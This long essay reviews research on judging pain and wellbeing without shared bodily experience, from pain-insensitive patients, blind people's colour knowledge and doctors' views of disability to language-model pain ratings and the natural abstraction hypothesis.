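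Stronger activity in the two regions went with stronger physical arousal in the controls, but not in the patients. The patients' empathy scores were related to activity along the midline of the brain, in regions that people use to take another person's perspective. According to *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, one of these regions is the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and when patients looked at faces, their scores were also related to activity further back, in the posterior cingulate cortex. Controls showed no such relation. Danziger thinks the patients were working out what the injured person must feel, perhaps by comparing it to their own emotional pain, such as grief or being left out. He calls this process "far from automatic".

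These results rule out the simplest version of mirror matching. When the insula and mid-cingulate cortex respond to someone else's injury, the observer's brain can't always be replaying its own pain, since these patients had none to replay. Danziger's team thinks the activity may reflect how unpleasant and important the sight is. In *Hard to ignore*, Cocks discusses a later experiment that makes this more plausible. Researchers applied pressure that would hurt most people to two people who couldn't feel pain, and the whole set of regions often called the "pain matrix" responded normally. If these regions can be active in someone who feels no pain, their activity is a poor sign of pain, and the scans of Danziger's patients don't show that they shared the pain they saw.

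A weaker version of mirror matching could still be true. The scanner couldn't measure the amygdala, a region important for emotion, because nearby bone interfered with the signal, and Danziger accepts that mirroring might happen there. Finer-grained scans of people who do feel pain have also found similar patterns of activity in the anterior insula when they see an injured hand and when their own hand hurts. Marco Iacoboni, a neuroscientist who studies mirror neurons, thinks that ordinary empathy uses both mirroring and the midline regions.

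The link between arousal and brain activity in the controls looks similar to the bodily resonance that Fuchs describes. That resonance may well be real and usually part of empathy. But the patients in the 2006 study recognized pain in faces about as well as the controls did, so resonance with pain in particular does not seem necessary for that task.

Similarly, when people born without a limb see an injury to the kind of limb they lack, brain regions associated with emotional empathy respond, including the anterior insula. *Pain suffering and the self* cites this alongside the findings on people who can't feel pain, and suggests that in both groups, distress at other people's injuries can come from thinking about what those people are going through. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher who commented on the 2009 study for Science News, gave two everyday examples: a man's understanding of menstrual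 pain and anyone's sympathy for a dog with a hurt tail.

### Colour for people born blind

John Locke wrote about a blind man who announced that he finally understood what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke used the story to argue that words can't give someone the idea of a colour he has never seen. Psychologists have since found that people born blind know more about colour than the story suggests, though their knowledge has gaps.

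Armin Saysani and colleagues (2018) asked blind and sighted people how similar pairs of colours were, giving them only the colours' names. They used statistics to turn the ratings into a map with similar colours close together. On average, the map for people born blind looked much like the colour wheel, with orange between red and yellow. The blind participants varied more from person to person than the sighted ones, as Danziger's patients did.

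In 2019, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared what 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people knew about how animals look. The blind and sighted participants agreed fairly well about size, shape and texture, and disagreed most about colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest of these to put into words, so the blind participants seem to have inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was, rather than memorising what sighted people told them. For example, they thought bats had skin like mammals and a shape like birds. This works badly for colour, because little else about an elephant implies that it is grey.

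In 2021 Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that people born blind were less likely than sighted people to answer "yellow" for bananas or "red" for stop signs. But both groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. They thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and gave similar reasons. They also extended this reasoning to objects the researchers had made up.

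Pain has arbitrary facts of this kind too. A light knock on the elbow can hurt intensely for a moment, because a nerve runs close under the skin, while a deep cut may hardly hurt at first. Someone who reasoned only from the amount of damage would get both wrong. This may be part of why the patients did worse on the accident clips, although the study didn't test it.

The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a blind person hears relatively few remarks about elephants, whereas a language model has probably read that they are grey thousands of times. The model should therefore do well on arbitrary facts that people write down, including the one about elbows. If it has gaps, they are more likely to be in what people see and feel but rarely mention. Also, a blind person can know the colour wheel without knowing what red looks like.

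### What carries over to AI systems

A language model could be worse or better than Danziger's patients at judging pain. The patients know fear, grief and embarrassment, and may use these to make sense of physical pain. They also grew up with parents and friends who yelped, limped and told them to be careful. A language model may have no feelings to draw on, and it has never lived with anyone. But it has learned from more descriptions of injuries than a person could read in a lifetime, and it has no memories of bad falls that didn't hurt to mislead it.

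Patients can also tell researchers that they feel no pain, and researchers can check by pinching them. Nobody has an equally good check for an AI system. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers altered the internal activity of language models to induce what they call a pain state. They then offered each model a choice between a button that would relieve its pain and one that did nothing. In some versions, the first button also deleted the user's poems and photographs of their children. Afterwards, they asked the model to choose a word for its state from a list that included "pain", "calm" and "bread". According to the paper's full title, the models "do not report injected pain states". This could mean that they felt nothing, or that whatever went on inside them had no effect on their answers.

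How well a model judges other people's pain is easier to measure. The patients' results suggest that a system that has never felt pain may judge it well when someone describes or shows it, but underestimate it when nobody does. Several recent studies address the first case.

In the closest of them, Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to read 43 accounts, all in Spanish, by people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes chronic pain throughout the body. For each one, the model rated the severity of the person's pain and suffering from 0 to 10, and also how far the illness disrupted their life. A psychologist and a physiotherapist had already rated the same accounts. The model's typical error, measured against the experts' ratings, was 1.20 points for severity and 1.44 for disability. (This is the root mean squared error,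 which counts large misses more heavily than small ones.)

The researchers also report a weighted agreement with the experts of more than 0.95, which sounds better than it is. Weighted agreement gives partial credit for near misses. In one common version, the credit for each rating is

1 − (difference / 10)²

on a scale from 0 to 10. A rater who was wrong by two points every time would still score 0.96.

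The patients' own answers to a standard questionnaire about the effects of fibromyalgia provide a more telling comparison. At the model's default setting, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.49 with these answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of the mismatch was probably unavoidable, because the questionnaire covered only the past seven days, while many of the accounts covered years. The ratings clearly contained some information about how ill these people were, but not enough to replace asking them.

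GPT-4 also erred in the opposite direction from Danziger's patients. It slightly overestimated both pain and disability, even though the researchers had instructed it not to inflate the scores and to allow for people's ways of coping. This doesn't contradict the suggested pattern, since the writers had described their suffering at length. But it suggests that a model reading about suffering may take the most dramatic sentences too much at face value, which is a different problem from failing to recognize pain. The researchers ran the experiment in April 2024, and newer models may do better.

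*Reading between the lines* (2026) reports that language models matched or exceeded people at working out from text alone what someone was feeling, though it concerns emotions, not physical pain. In *Few-Shot Prompting with Vision Language Model for Pain Classification*, researchers turned recordings of infants' cries into images of their sound frequencies and showed them to an OpenAI model. Given only 16 labelled examples, it classified 83% of the cries correctly. How impressive this is depends on how many of the cries were cries of pain, because always guessing the more common answer can also score well.

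Some apparent failures come from the way researchers question the models. In *Assessing Pain Catastrophizing Through Free-Text Responses*, four models, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated people's writing for pain catastrophizing, a pattern of negative thoughts and feelings about pain. Their ratings were inconsistent when the researchers gave them all the texts in a single file. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) re-examines a test in which models rate 2,500 computer-generated portraits for 40 emotions. It finds that the models can go from below to above the experts' level of agreement when researchers stop relying on the ratings the models write out as text. If a model rated pain too low, researchers would first have to rule out their own method as the cause.

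Feeling pain themselves doesn't make people fair judges of it in others, and doctors have a record of treating pain differently depending on a patient's race or sex. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences* reports that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini suggested the same opioid treatment regardless of the patient's race or sex. This consistency is an advantage if it holds up in practice, but a model could also be consistent by underestimating everyone's pain equally.

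None of these studies tested a model on injuries shown without a reaction, the case in which Danziger's patients underestimated pain. It is therefore still a hypothesis that AI systems would underestimate it too. The patients did well with bare descriptions of events, such as having a tooth drilled, even though nobody in them cried out. A language model is likely to do well with these too, so tests for a deficit should use visual material.

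A test could use Danziger's method. Researchers would show a vision-language model silent clips of accidents with no face visible and ask how much each one hurt. They would also ask it to describe what happened, to check that it had recognized the accident, and to rate a written description of the same accident. If it rated the descriptions about as people do but the clips much lower, its mistakes would resemble those of the patients. If it rated both about as people do, reading about injuries can make up for never having had one, at least for accidents that people often write about. The result would matter to a care home that uses cameras to watch for falls, because a resident who hits the floor hard may get up without making a sound.

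## Doctors' judgements of life with a disability

Danziger's patients underestimated an experience they had never had. A doctor who can walk, see and hear has a similar problem when she judges the life of a patient who can't. Doctors and patients often disagree about how well the patient's life is going, and the doctors usually have the gloomier view. They disagree even though the doctor shares most of the patient's bodily experiences, such as hunger and tiredness, and might expect to have a fair idea of how his life is going.

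### A survey of American doctors

For *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (2021), Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues posted a questionnaire and $50 in cash to 1,400 American doctors, chosen at random from seven specialties including family medicine, neurology and orthopaedic surgery. They received 714 completed questionnaires, a response rate of 61% after adjustments. One question asked how "the overall quality of life of persons with significant disability" compares in general with that of people without a disability. The five options ranged from "a lot better" to "a lot worse", and 82.4% of the doctors chose "a little worse" or "a lot worse". Because the figure combines these two answers, it doesn't show how much worse most doctors thought quality of life was.

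About 36% of the doctors had a significant disability themselves or had a family member with one. Of these doctors, 84.0% chose "worse", a similar share to the 81.7% among the rest. Many of them may have had a disabled relative rather than a disability of their own, so the similarity doesn't prove that living with a disability makes no difference to a doctor's opinion. Only 25 respondents needed an accommodation for a disability at work, too few to analyse separately.

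Iezzoni and colleagues regard the answers as a sign of bias, and doubt that four-fifths of doctors would say the same about a racial minority. This conclusion is a little hasty, because the question was about the average. If disabled people's lives are somewhat worse on average, whether from pain, lack of money or how other people treat them, a doctor who ticked "a little worse" was right.

Some doctors make mistakes about disabled patients that are hard to defend, because the patients could easily have corrected them. Some believe that nobody with a spinal cord injury can feel pain below the injury, so they take a skin sample from the patient's leg without an anaesthetic, which can be excruciating. Others assume that a disabled woman with early breast cancer won't much mind losing the breast, or that disabled women don't need contraception.

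### Disabled people's own ratings

Researchers call this disagreement the disability paradox, after a 1999 paper. In *The disability paradox*, Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people and found that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. This is a small majority, and it is a paradox only to someone who expected far fewer. Those who rated their quality of life well and those who rated it badly gave similar explanations, citing the balance between body, mind and spirit and how they got on with the people around them.

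A larger and more recent survey had similar results. *Australian arm of the International Spinal Cord Injury (Aus-InSCI) Community Survey* (Kifley, Arora and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from 1,518 Australians who had had a spinal cord injury for at least a year, most of them for much longer. 62% rated their quality of life good or very good, 12% poor or very poor, and the rest neither. Ratings differed only modestly with the type of injury. They differed more with severe pain, which 79% of people with a poor quality of life had, compared with 34% of those with a good one. They also differed more with control over one's own life, which 39% of people with a poor quality of life said they had, compared with 89% of those with a good one. The survey took place at a single time, so it can't show how much these things affect quality of life and how much people who are already miserable see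 them more negatively.

The same paper cites a finding that supports the doctors. In earlier studies, people with spinal cord injuries reported life satisfaction between 0.75 and 1 standard deviations below that of the general population. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen person with such an injury would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen member of the public only 24% to 30% of the time. Most people with the injury can still think their lives are good even though their average satisfaction is well below that of the general population.

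Results for other disabilities vary. Puvill, Kusumastuti and colleagues (2019) studied 66,561 older Europeans in *Do psychosocial factors modify the negative association between disability and life satisfaction*. They describe a negative association between disability and life satisfaction, with large differences among disabled people. In *Life Satisfaction Among Individuals with Physical Disabilities in Saudi Arabia*, about half of the participants were dissatisfied with their lives. But the paper also mentions a study in which 78% of Saudi adolescents without disabilities were dissatisfied, so disability may not explain the first result.

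Doctors who think that disabled people are on average worse off may thus be right, but they are more likely to be wrong about how much worse off. Gerhart, Koziol-McLain and colleagues (1994), in *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury*, asked 153 emergency care doctors, nurses and technicians to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury, and compared their answers with those of 128 people who had an injury high in the spinal cord. Only 18% of the staff thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92% of the survivors were. Only 17% of the staff expected an average or better quality of life, while 86% of the survivors reported one.

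*Uninformed Consent* (Gerhart and Corbet, 1995) adds questions about self-esteem, which the staff answered once for themselves as they were and again as they imagined they would after the injury.

| Share who agreed that they | Staff as they were | Survivors | Staff imagining the injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| have worth as a person | 98% | 95% | 55% |
| are satisfied with themselves overall | 95% | 72% | 57% |
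| sometimes feel useless | 50% | 73% | 91% |
| sometimes think they are no good | 26% | 39% | 83% |

The staff were right that people with the injury feel useless more often and are less satisfied with themselves. But only just over half of the staff expected that they would still feel like people of worth after such an injury, while nearly all the survivors did.

One weakness of this comparison is that it leaves out people who died, some of whom may have wanted to die. But they could hardly account for the whole gap. The share who were glad to be alive would fall from 92% to 18% only if the survey had missed about four people for every survivor it included, and none of those missing had been glad to be alive.

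A stronger objection is that imagining one's own injury isn't the same as judging a patient. A study listed by the American disability scholar Carol Gill on the Independent Living Institute's website answers this objection, because the hospital staff in it were judging real patients, whom they could have asked. Patients in rehabilitation after a spinal cord injury rated their own depression about the same as the general population did, but the staff consistently thought they were more depressed than that.

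### Why healthy people guess too low

Someone who tries to imagine being paralysed usually imagines becoming paralysed. She pictures waking up unable to move her legs, with a third-floor flat and a job that keeps her on her feet. *Considering Adaptation in Preference Elicitations* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2005) describes this as one explanation of the gap between patients' and the public's judgements: healthy people think about the onset of a condition and forget that people adapt to it. A man who has used a wheelchair for twelve years, for example, has already moved to the ground floor. Emergency staff may be especially prone to this mistake because they meet patients in the first hours after an injury and seldom see them again. Simulations such as the Parkinson's tremor that Loue describes have the same limitation, since a student who struggles with a toothbrush for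 ten minutes experiences the initial difficulty but has no time to adapt.

People would probably underestimate wellbeing with a disability even if they pictured the twelfth year of it, because they concentrate on what would be different. Psychologists call this the focusing illusion. A sighted man asked about life as a blind person thinks of driving and sunsets but overlooks the radio at breakfast, his quarrel with his brother and his bad back, which would go on as before and take up much more of the day.

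The patients may also really have become happier. In *Ignorance of hedonic adaptation to hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues studied people with kidney failure who depended on a machine to clean their blood. Patients and matched healthy people recorded their moods repeatedly over a week on a handheld computer, so the comparison didn't rely on a single rating of their whole lives. The patients were not detectably less happy. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*, they rated their mood in a typical week slightly higher than the healthy group did (0.78 compared with 0.67), though their recorded moods were slightly lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study was small and might have missed a modest difference, but not the misery that healthy people predicted.

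The dialysis patients made the same mistake as the healthy people. According to The Psychologist, they thought they would be much happier if they had never been ill, although their moods were already close to healthy people's. Their illness had taught them what life on dialysis was like, but not what their lives would have been like without it. The argument from the shared body relies heavily on experience, but here experience seems to be a good guide to only one side of the comparison.

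Adaptation is easier to study as it happens. A colostomy is an opening in the belly through which the bowel empties into a bag, and surgeons can later reverse some of them. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months after the operation. As they had predicted, patients with permanent colostomies adapted better than those whose colostomies might be reversed. Presumably someone who expects a reversal has less reason to get used to the bag. Because patients weren't assigned to the two groups at random, the groups probably also had different diseases, so the result is only suggestive.

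Not everyone adapts to disability. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites studies in which some people's wellbeing declined for years after they became disabled. Life satisfaction tended to fall more steeply for people disabled in youth or old age than for those disabled in mid-life.

A sceptic can say that the patients have changed how they use the scale. Researchers call this response shift, or scale recalibration when only the meaning of the numbers has changed. A keen hillwalker might rate his health 7 out of 10 when comparing himself with his climbing friends. Ten years after a stroke, he might say 7 again, but now compare himself with the others at his day centre. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006) point out in *It must be awful for them* that anyone who rates a condition has to decide what the numbers mean as well as how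 bad the condition is.

This recalibration certainly happens. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* notes that people rate their health relative to others of about their own age, and answer differently when they know that researchers are surveying them as patients. But it concludes that recalibration can't be the main reason for the gap. Repeated records of mood, such as those of the dialysis patients, should be less vulnerable to recalibration because people have little need to compare themselves with others to report how they feel at the moment, although "cheerful" might still mean something different to them than it did before. *Misimagining the Unimaginable* argues that patients misreport their wellbeing and that healthy people mispredict it.

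Healthy people rate life with pain too highly, so doctors cannot correct their estimates for every condition simply by revising them upwards. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, found that people with pain valued being in pain less highly than people without it did. The researchers had expected healthy people to underestimate conditions that have no clear outward sign. Nearly all healthy people have felt pain, while very few have been paralysed, and this shared sensation can apparently make them too confident, perhaps because they judge years of pain by a toothache that lasted a weekend.

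### Barnes and her critics on adapted preferences

Even if the patients are reporting their feelings accurately, some philosophers doubt that this settles how well their lives are going. Adaptive preferences are those people form because better options are closed to them. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster illustrated them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If a man stops wanting to walk only because he can't, his contentment might be better evidence of his ability to adjust than of how well his life is going.

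Tom Shakespeare, a British sociologist who uses a wheelchair, distinguishes several kinds of adjustment in The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014). In his terms, adaptation is finding another way to do something, such as wheeling to the shops. Coping is lowering one's expectations, so that someone who used to want a ten-mile ramble is happy with half a mile, and accommodation is learning to value other things. The sceptic's doubt applies best to coping. Someone who adapts still gets to the shops, so there is no need to explain away their satisfaction.

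The American philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects the doubt altogether. In *The Minority Body* (2016), she argues that a physical disability is a "mere difference", which doesn't by itself make a person worse off, though it can in combination with other things, including how society treats her. Disabled people's testimony is an important part of her case. She argues that people can dismiss it as adaptive only if they already assume that disability is bad. Without that assumption, there is no reason to treat learning to enjoy life in a different body as a distortion of judgement. People don't usually discount a gay man's contentment on the grounds that he has got used to a life that his society makes harder.

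*Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* gives an example of the reasoning she objects to. Adults with Down syndrome rated their lives higher than the caregivers who answered on their behalf did, and the reviewers suggest that the adults may have too narrow a range of experience to compare. This could be true, but the caregivers had never had Down syndrome, so their range was narrow too. The review also suggests that the caregivers may have been comparing the person's life with their own.

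The philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu argue against Barnes that if disability were a mere difference, it would be hard to explain why causing it is wrong. Barnes replies that it is wrong to interfere with other people's bodies without their consent, and that even a change that leaves someone no worse off can be very hard to go through. A critic can also point out that a person may be satisfied with her life and still be worse off than she would otherwise have been. The survey answers mostly concern satisfaction, while Barnes's argument depends on how disabled people's lives compare with the lives they would otherwise have had.

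When disabled people do compare life with and without a disability, they disagree. Gerhart and Corbet cite a study in which many people disabled by injuries found the idea of becoming able-bodied again unattractive, or only partly attractive. These people had lived both with and without a disability, so they could compare the two. But 38% of the Australians who rated their quality of life good or very good also said that "I just want my life back" applied to them most or all of the time. Taking testimony seriously means counting both responses. This disagreement fits Barnes's view better than it may seem to, since she doesn't claim that every disabled person is as well off as she would have been without the disability. However, it does not establish that disability made no difference to how well off these people are.

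How much the dispute matters depends on the theory of wellbeing. For a hedonist, a good mood that comes from adaptation is as good as any other. A desire theorist has to decide whether the person's old desires or her new ones count. On an objective-list theory, wellbeing depends on what the person has in her life. Roberts reports that many disability theorists argue that most disabilities do not prevent happiness, relationships, achievement or knowledge.

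### Pricing health in years of life

Health services can't wait for philosophers to agree, because they have to decide which treatments to pay for. Many of them use a number for how good or bad it is to be in a given state of health, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. One common way to get the number is the time trade-off. As Johnson, Steffel and Goldstein (2005), in *Making Better Decisions*, describe it, the interviewer asks how many years in some state of health a person would exchange for a shorter life in perfect health. If a woman thinks that 7 years in full health would be exactly as good as 10 years with, say, severe arthritis, then for her

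value of the state = 7 / 10 = 0.7

Economists multiply this value by years to get quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. Ten years with her arthritis count as 7 QALYs, so a drug that cured it for those ten years would add 3.

A person may also think a state is worse than being dead, and then no number of healthy years, however small, is low enough to match it. Interviewers commonly deal with this by putting ten healthy years before the ten bad ones and comparing the whole twenty with a shorter healthy life. If she would accept just 4 healthy years in place of the twenty, and the value of the state is *v*, then

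10 + 10*v* = 4, so *v* = −0.6

She thinks the ten bad years are bad enough to cancel out six good ones. The lowest possible score is −1, for someone who would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the bad years that follow.

The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire applies this to patients in general. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each with five levels of severity, for 3,125 possible states. A value set gives each state a number. According to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, researchers produced the new UK value set by interviewing 1,200 adults in 2023, mostly by video call. Each adult valued ten states by time trade-off, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rest. The worst state, with the most severe problems in all five areas, scores −0.567, which corresponds to accepting about 4.3 healthy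 years in the twenty-year comparison.

This score can't fairly be compared directly with the 92% of spinal injury survivors who were glad to be alive, because the worst state includes extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression, which most of them presumably didn't have. People with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, have the worst possible mobility and self-care. *Residual Cognitive Capacities* discusses a survey of 65 of them, in which 72% said they were happy. A healthy person in one of these interviews could easily read "unable to wash or dress" and assume that despair comes with it, even if told otherwise.

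### Whether patients or the public should do the valuing

The 1,200 adults were members of the public, and most of them had never been in most of the states they valued. Patients usually give their own condition a higher value than the public does. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the public values life with some form of paralysis at 0.5 and the people who live with it value it at 0.8. An operation that saves a paralysed man's life and gives him ten more years is then worth 5 QALYs on the public's figure and 8 on the patients'. The same operation on a man who can walk is worth 10. Using the public's lower figure therefore puts disabled people at a greater disadvantage when money is short.

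The effect is reversed for a treatment that cures the paralysis. Ten years of walking are worth 5 extra QALYs using the public's figure but only 2 using the patients'. A health service that adopted the patients' figure would value disabled lives more highly but spend less on curing or preventing the disability. Some of the people who gave the higher ratings would be unhappy with that result.

Supporters of asking the public say that taxpayers fund the health service and that anyone might need it one day. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to buy, prefers the public's values. The obvious objection is that the public doesn't know what it is valuing. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) discusses the same conflict as one between decision utility, which reflects what people would choose, and experience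 utility, which reflects how they feel. Dialysis patients, for example, may have close to normal moods but would still sacrifice a great deal for a working kidney.

When researchers ask directly whose life to save, people place nearly equal value on saving someone with paraplegia and someone who can walk. So the public doesn't seem to endorse what its own answers in trade-off interviews imply. Those interviews may measure how much people dread a condition, which is useful for deciding how hard to try to prevent it but a poor guide to whether someone who has it should live.

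One possible compromise is to keep asking the public but to tell them first what patients say about the condition. This would address the public's ignorance, but someone would still have to choose which patients to quote.

### Learning from people further along

A doctor can use her experience of her own body to judge some parts of a paralysed man's life well, but not others. She knows how a sore shoulder feels, and he may get one from pushing his wheels. Her guess about the wheelchair is worse, because she imagines it as a loss, while he has used it to get about for twelve years. Another wheelchair user, whose body is more like his, would probably guess better but could still be wrong, since the Australians with similar injuries gave every answer from very good to very poor.

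Having a disabled body is not enough to know what life with a disability will be like. A newly injured man knows in his first week how it feels to have no sensation in his legs, but he may be as badly informed as his doctor about what his life will be like in ten years. Halpern and Arnold (2008), in *Affective Forecasting*, observe that patients facing serious decisions make assumptions about how they will adjust, and that nobody had directly studied how accurate these assumptions are. Outside medicine, people predict their future feelings poorly. Gerhart and Corbet worry that some patients refuse treatment in the days after an injury because of a poor prediction, which their doctor's equally poor prediction supports.

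Larry McAfee, who had quadriplegia, persuaded the courts in Georgia to let him die. He decided to live after other long-term survivors sent him ideas and people in the community offered him help. He already knew more about being paralysed than any doctor, but he needed other people to tell him how else a person in his condition might live.

Disabled patients' reports about their own lives need checking, like any others. Roberts argues that officials who award benefits should believe people's accounts of their own bodies more readily but also verify them, and admits that it is hard to verify them without undermining that trust. This is usually easier for doctors, because patients have little to gain from pretending that their lives are better than they are.

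If words can correct a doctor's guess, they can in principle also inform a language model, which learns only from text. A model's training text includes a good deal of writing by people who live with paralysis, blindness or kidney failure, but many more novels, news reports and medical notes by people who only imagined these conditions. Learning to predict all this text does not in itself favour the first-hand accounts, so a model could pick up the healthy majority's mistake without ever having had a healthy body. Researchers can look for this error by comparing the model's predictions with how people with these conditions rate their own lives.

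## The natural abstraction argument applied to wellbeing

The main argument that an AI system doesn't need a body to understand wellbeing is that people and machines can learn many of the same concepts from the same world. On this argument, people have the concept of a tree because the world contains trees, and any capable learner that has to predict what happens around trees will end up with much the same concept. If wellbeing is like trees in this respect, a learner can learn about it by reading instead of by having a body.

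The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed this idea since about 2020. He calls it the natural abstraction hypothesis, after the summaries, or abstractions, that many learners would share.

### The claims inside the hypothesis

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that the world has compact summaries. For example, a gear contains a huge number of atoms, but an engineer needs only its rotation angle to predict the rest of the gearbox. The jiggling of its atoms has no predictable effect a few inches away, because noise drowns it out. Convergence is the claim that many kinds of learner settle on roughly the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and speech.

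*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, explains convergence with the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading, but not how each of the cat's hairs is moving. A dog chasing the cat needs the same information, and so does a robot lawnmower that has to avoid it. Learners with very different goals often have to predict the same things, so they keep the same information and discard the rest.

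The reviewers also draw out a claim that is easy to overlook, which is that natural abstractions are distinct from one another. One learner might track how fast a gear is turning, and another its temperature. But a learner could also track a mixture,

*a* × speed + *b* × temperature

for any numbers *a* and *b*. If every learner chose its own mixture, they would all be summarising the same gear without sharing a concept. The hypothesis therefore needs most learners to track speed and temperature themselves and not arbitrary blends of them.

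Wellbeing might be such a blend. Mood, pain, friendship and achievement could each be a natural abstraction while the weights people give them are not. Blackford raised much the same worry about Harris's use of "well-being". An AI system could then know a great deal about a patient's mood, pain and friendships without weighing them as she does, and her doctor might also weigh them differently.

### Natural latents

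*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the hypothesis a mathematical form. A latent variable is something a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Nobody sees the temperature of a gas, for example, but it explains why thermometers at opposite ends of a room agree. A latent variable Λ is a natural latent over two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, if it meets two conditions, at least approximately.

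Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the two observations have to do with each other. For someone who already knows Λ, seeing *X*₁ gives no further help in predicting *X*₂:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

Redundancy means that a learner could work out Λ from either observation alone:

H(Λ | *X*₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | *X*₂) ≤ ε

Here H is the average remaining uncertainty about Λ, in bits, and ε is a small number. Someone waiting for the result of a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

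The central result links two latent variables that may belong to different learners. Suppose Λ mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and another variable, Λ′, is redundant, so that a learner could recover it from either. Then Λ nearly determines Λ′. If the error in mediation is at most ε₁ and the error in redundancy at most ε₂, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

If there are no errors, a learner can calculate Λ′ from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone and always get the same answer. But *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ, so the two answers must also be independent given Λ. Two answers that always match can be independent only if neither varies. So once Λ is known, Λ′ can have only one value.

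Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and that each explains the connection between them with a latent variable. If Alice's is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's mediates, so Bob's variable determines hers. If his is natural too, hers also determines his, and they have the same concept in different notation. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent is guaranteed to be determined by Bob's variable, whatever his variable is. Bob might simply memorise *X*₁, which mediates because someone who knows *X*₁ learns nothing more about *X*₂ by seeing *X*₁ again. His variable then determines Alice's only if hers can be recovered from *X*₁ alone. He might memorise *X*₂ instead, so hers must also be recoverable from *X*₂ alone.

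The result doesn't show that real learners form natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell have an informal reason to expect that they do: a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, and learners with limited memory have to save space. Chan and his co-authors noted in 2023 that nobody had proved a theorem that learners will converge, and that major experiments were still missing. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field still has only one to ten full-time researchers.

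### Two batches of coin flips

A bent coin shows how the two conditions work in practice. Someone flips it 500 times, and then another 500 times. *X*₁ is the first batch, *X*₂ is the second, and Λ is the coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads. If the true bias is *p*, the typical error in estimating it from *n* flips is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is largest for a fair coin, at √(0.25 / 500), or about 0.02. Either batch therefore gives the bias to within about 0.02, which approximately satisfies redundancy. The bias also satisfies mediation. A learner who sees 350 heads in the first batch should expect about 350 in the second, but if she already knew the bias was 0.7, the first batch would not change her prediction.

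One learner might write a coin's bias as 0.7, another as odds of 7 to 3, and a third might keep a list of the first 500 results. The first two can convert exactly between their numbers, and the third can get close to both by counting the heads.

A cruder concept, such as whether the coin favours heads, is easy to recover from either batch but doesn't mediate. Someone who knows only this still learns a lot about the second batch from seeing 350 heads in the first, since the bias could otherwise have been 0.52. By the theorem, a learner who tracks the bias can work out whether the coin favours heads, but not the reverse. Wentworth and Lorell calculate a similar case with batches of 1,000 flips, starting with every bias equally likely. Seeing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails is the majority in the other. The theorem then implies that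 knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

### Infection and wellbeing under the same test

None of these writers applies the test to medicine, so what follows is only an illustration of how it might come out.

Acute infection seems to fit well. A child with a kidney infection has a high temperature, her blood contains more white cells than usual, and she lies on the sofa refusing her supper. Each of these signs is evidence of infection on its own, so the evidence is redundant. Once a doctor knows how severe the infection is, the child's temperature is also much less useful for predicting how she will behave. The fit is imperfect because fever itself makes people listless. A dose of paracetamol can bring the child's temperature down and get her playing again while her kidney is still infected. But the concept doesn't seem to depend on having the patient's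 kind of body, since vets recognise infections in dogs from much the same signs.

The theorem guarantees something useful only when the evidence is quite good. Suppose for simplicity that half the patients are infected, that mediation is perfect, and that a doctor could be 99% sure of the diagnosis from either of two sources. Each source leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty, so any other learner whose concept explains the link between the sources has at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about whether a patient is infected. If each source makes the doctor only 89% sure, that limit rises to a full bit, which is the uncertainty of a learner with no information. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the doctor's concept and the learner's have anything in common.

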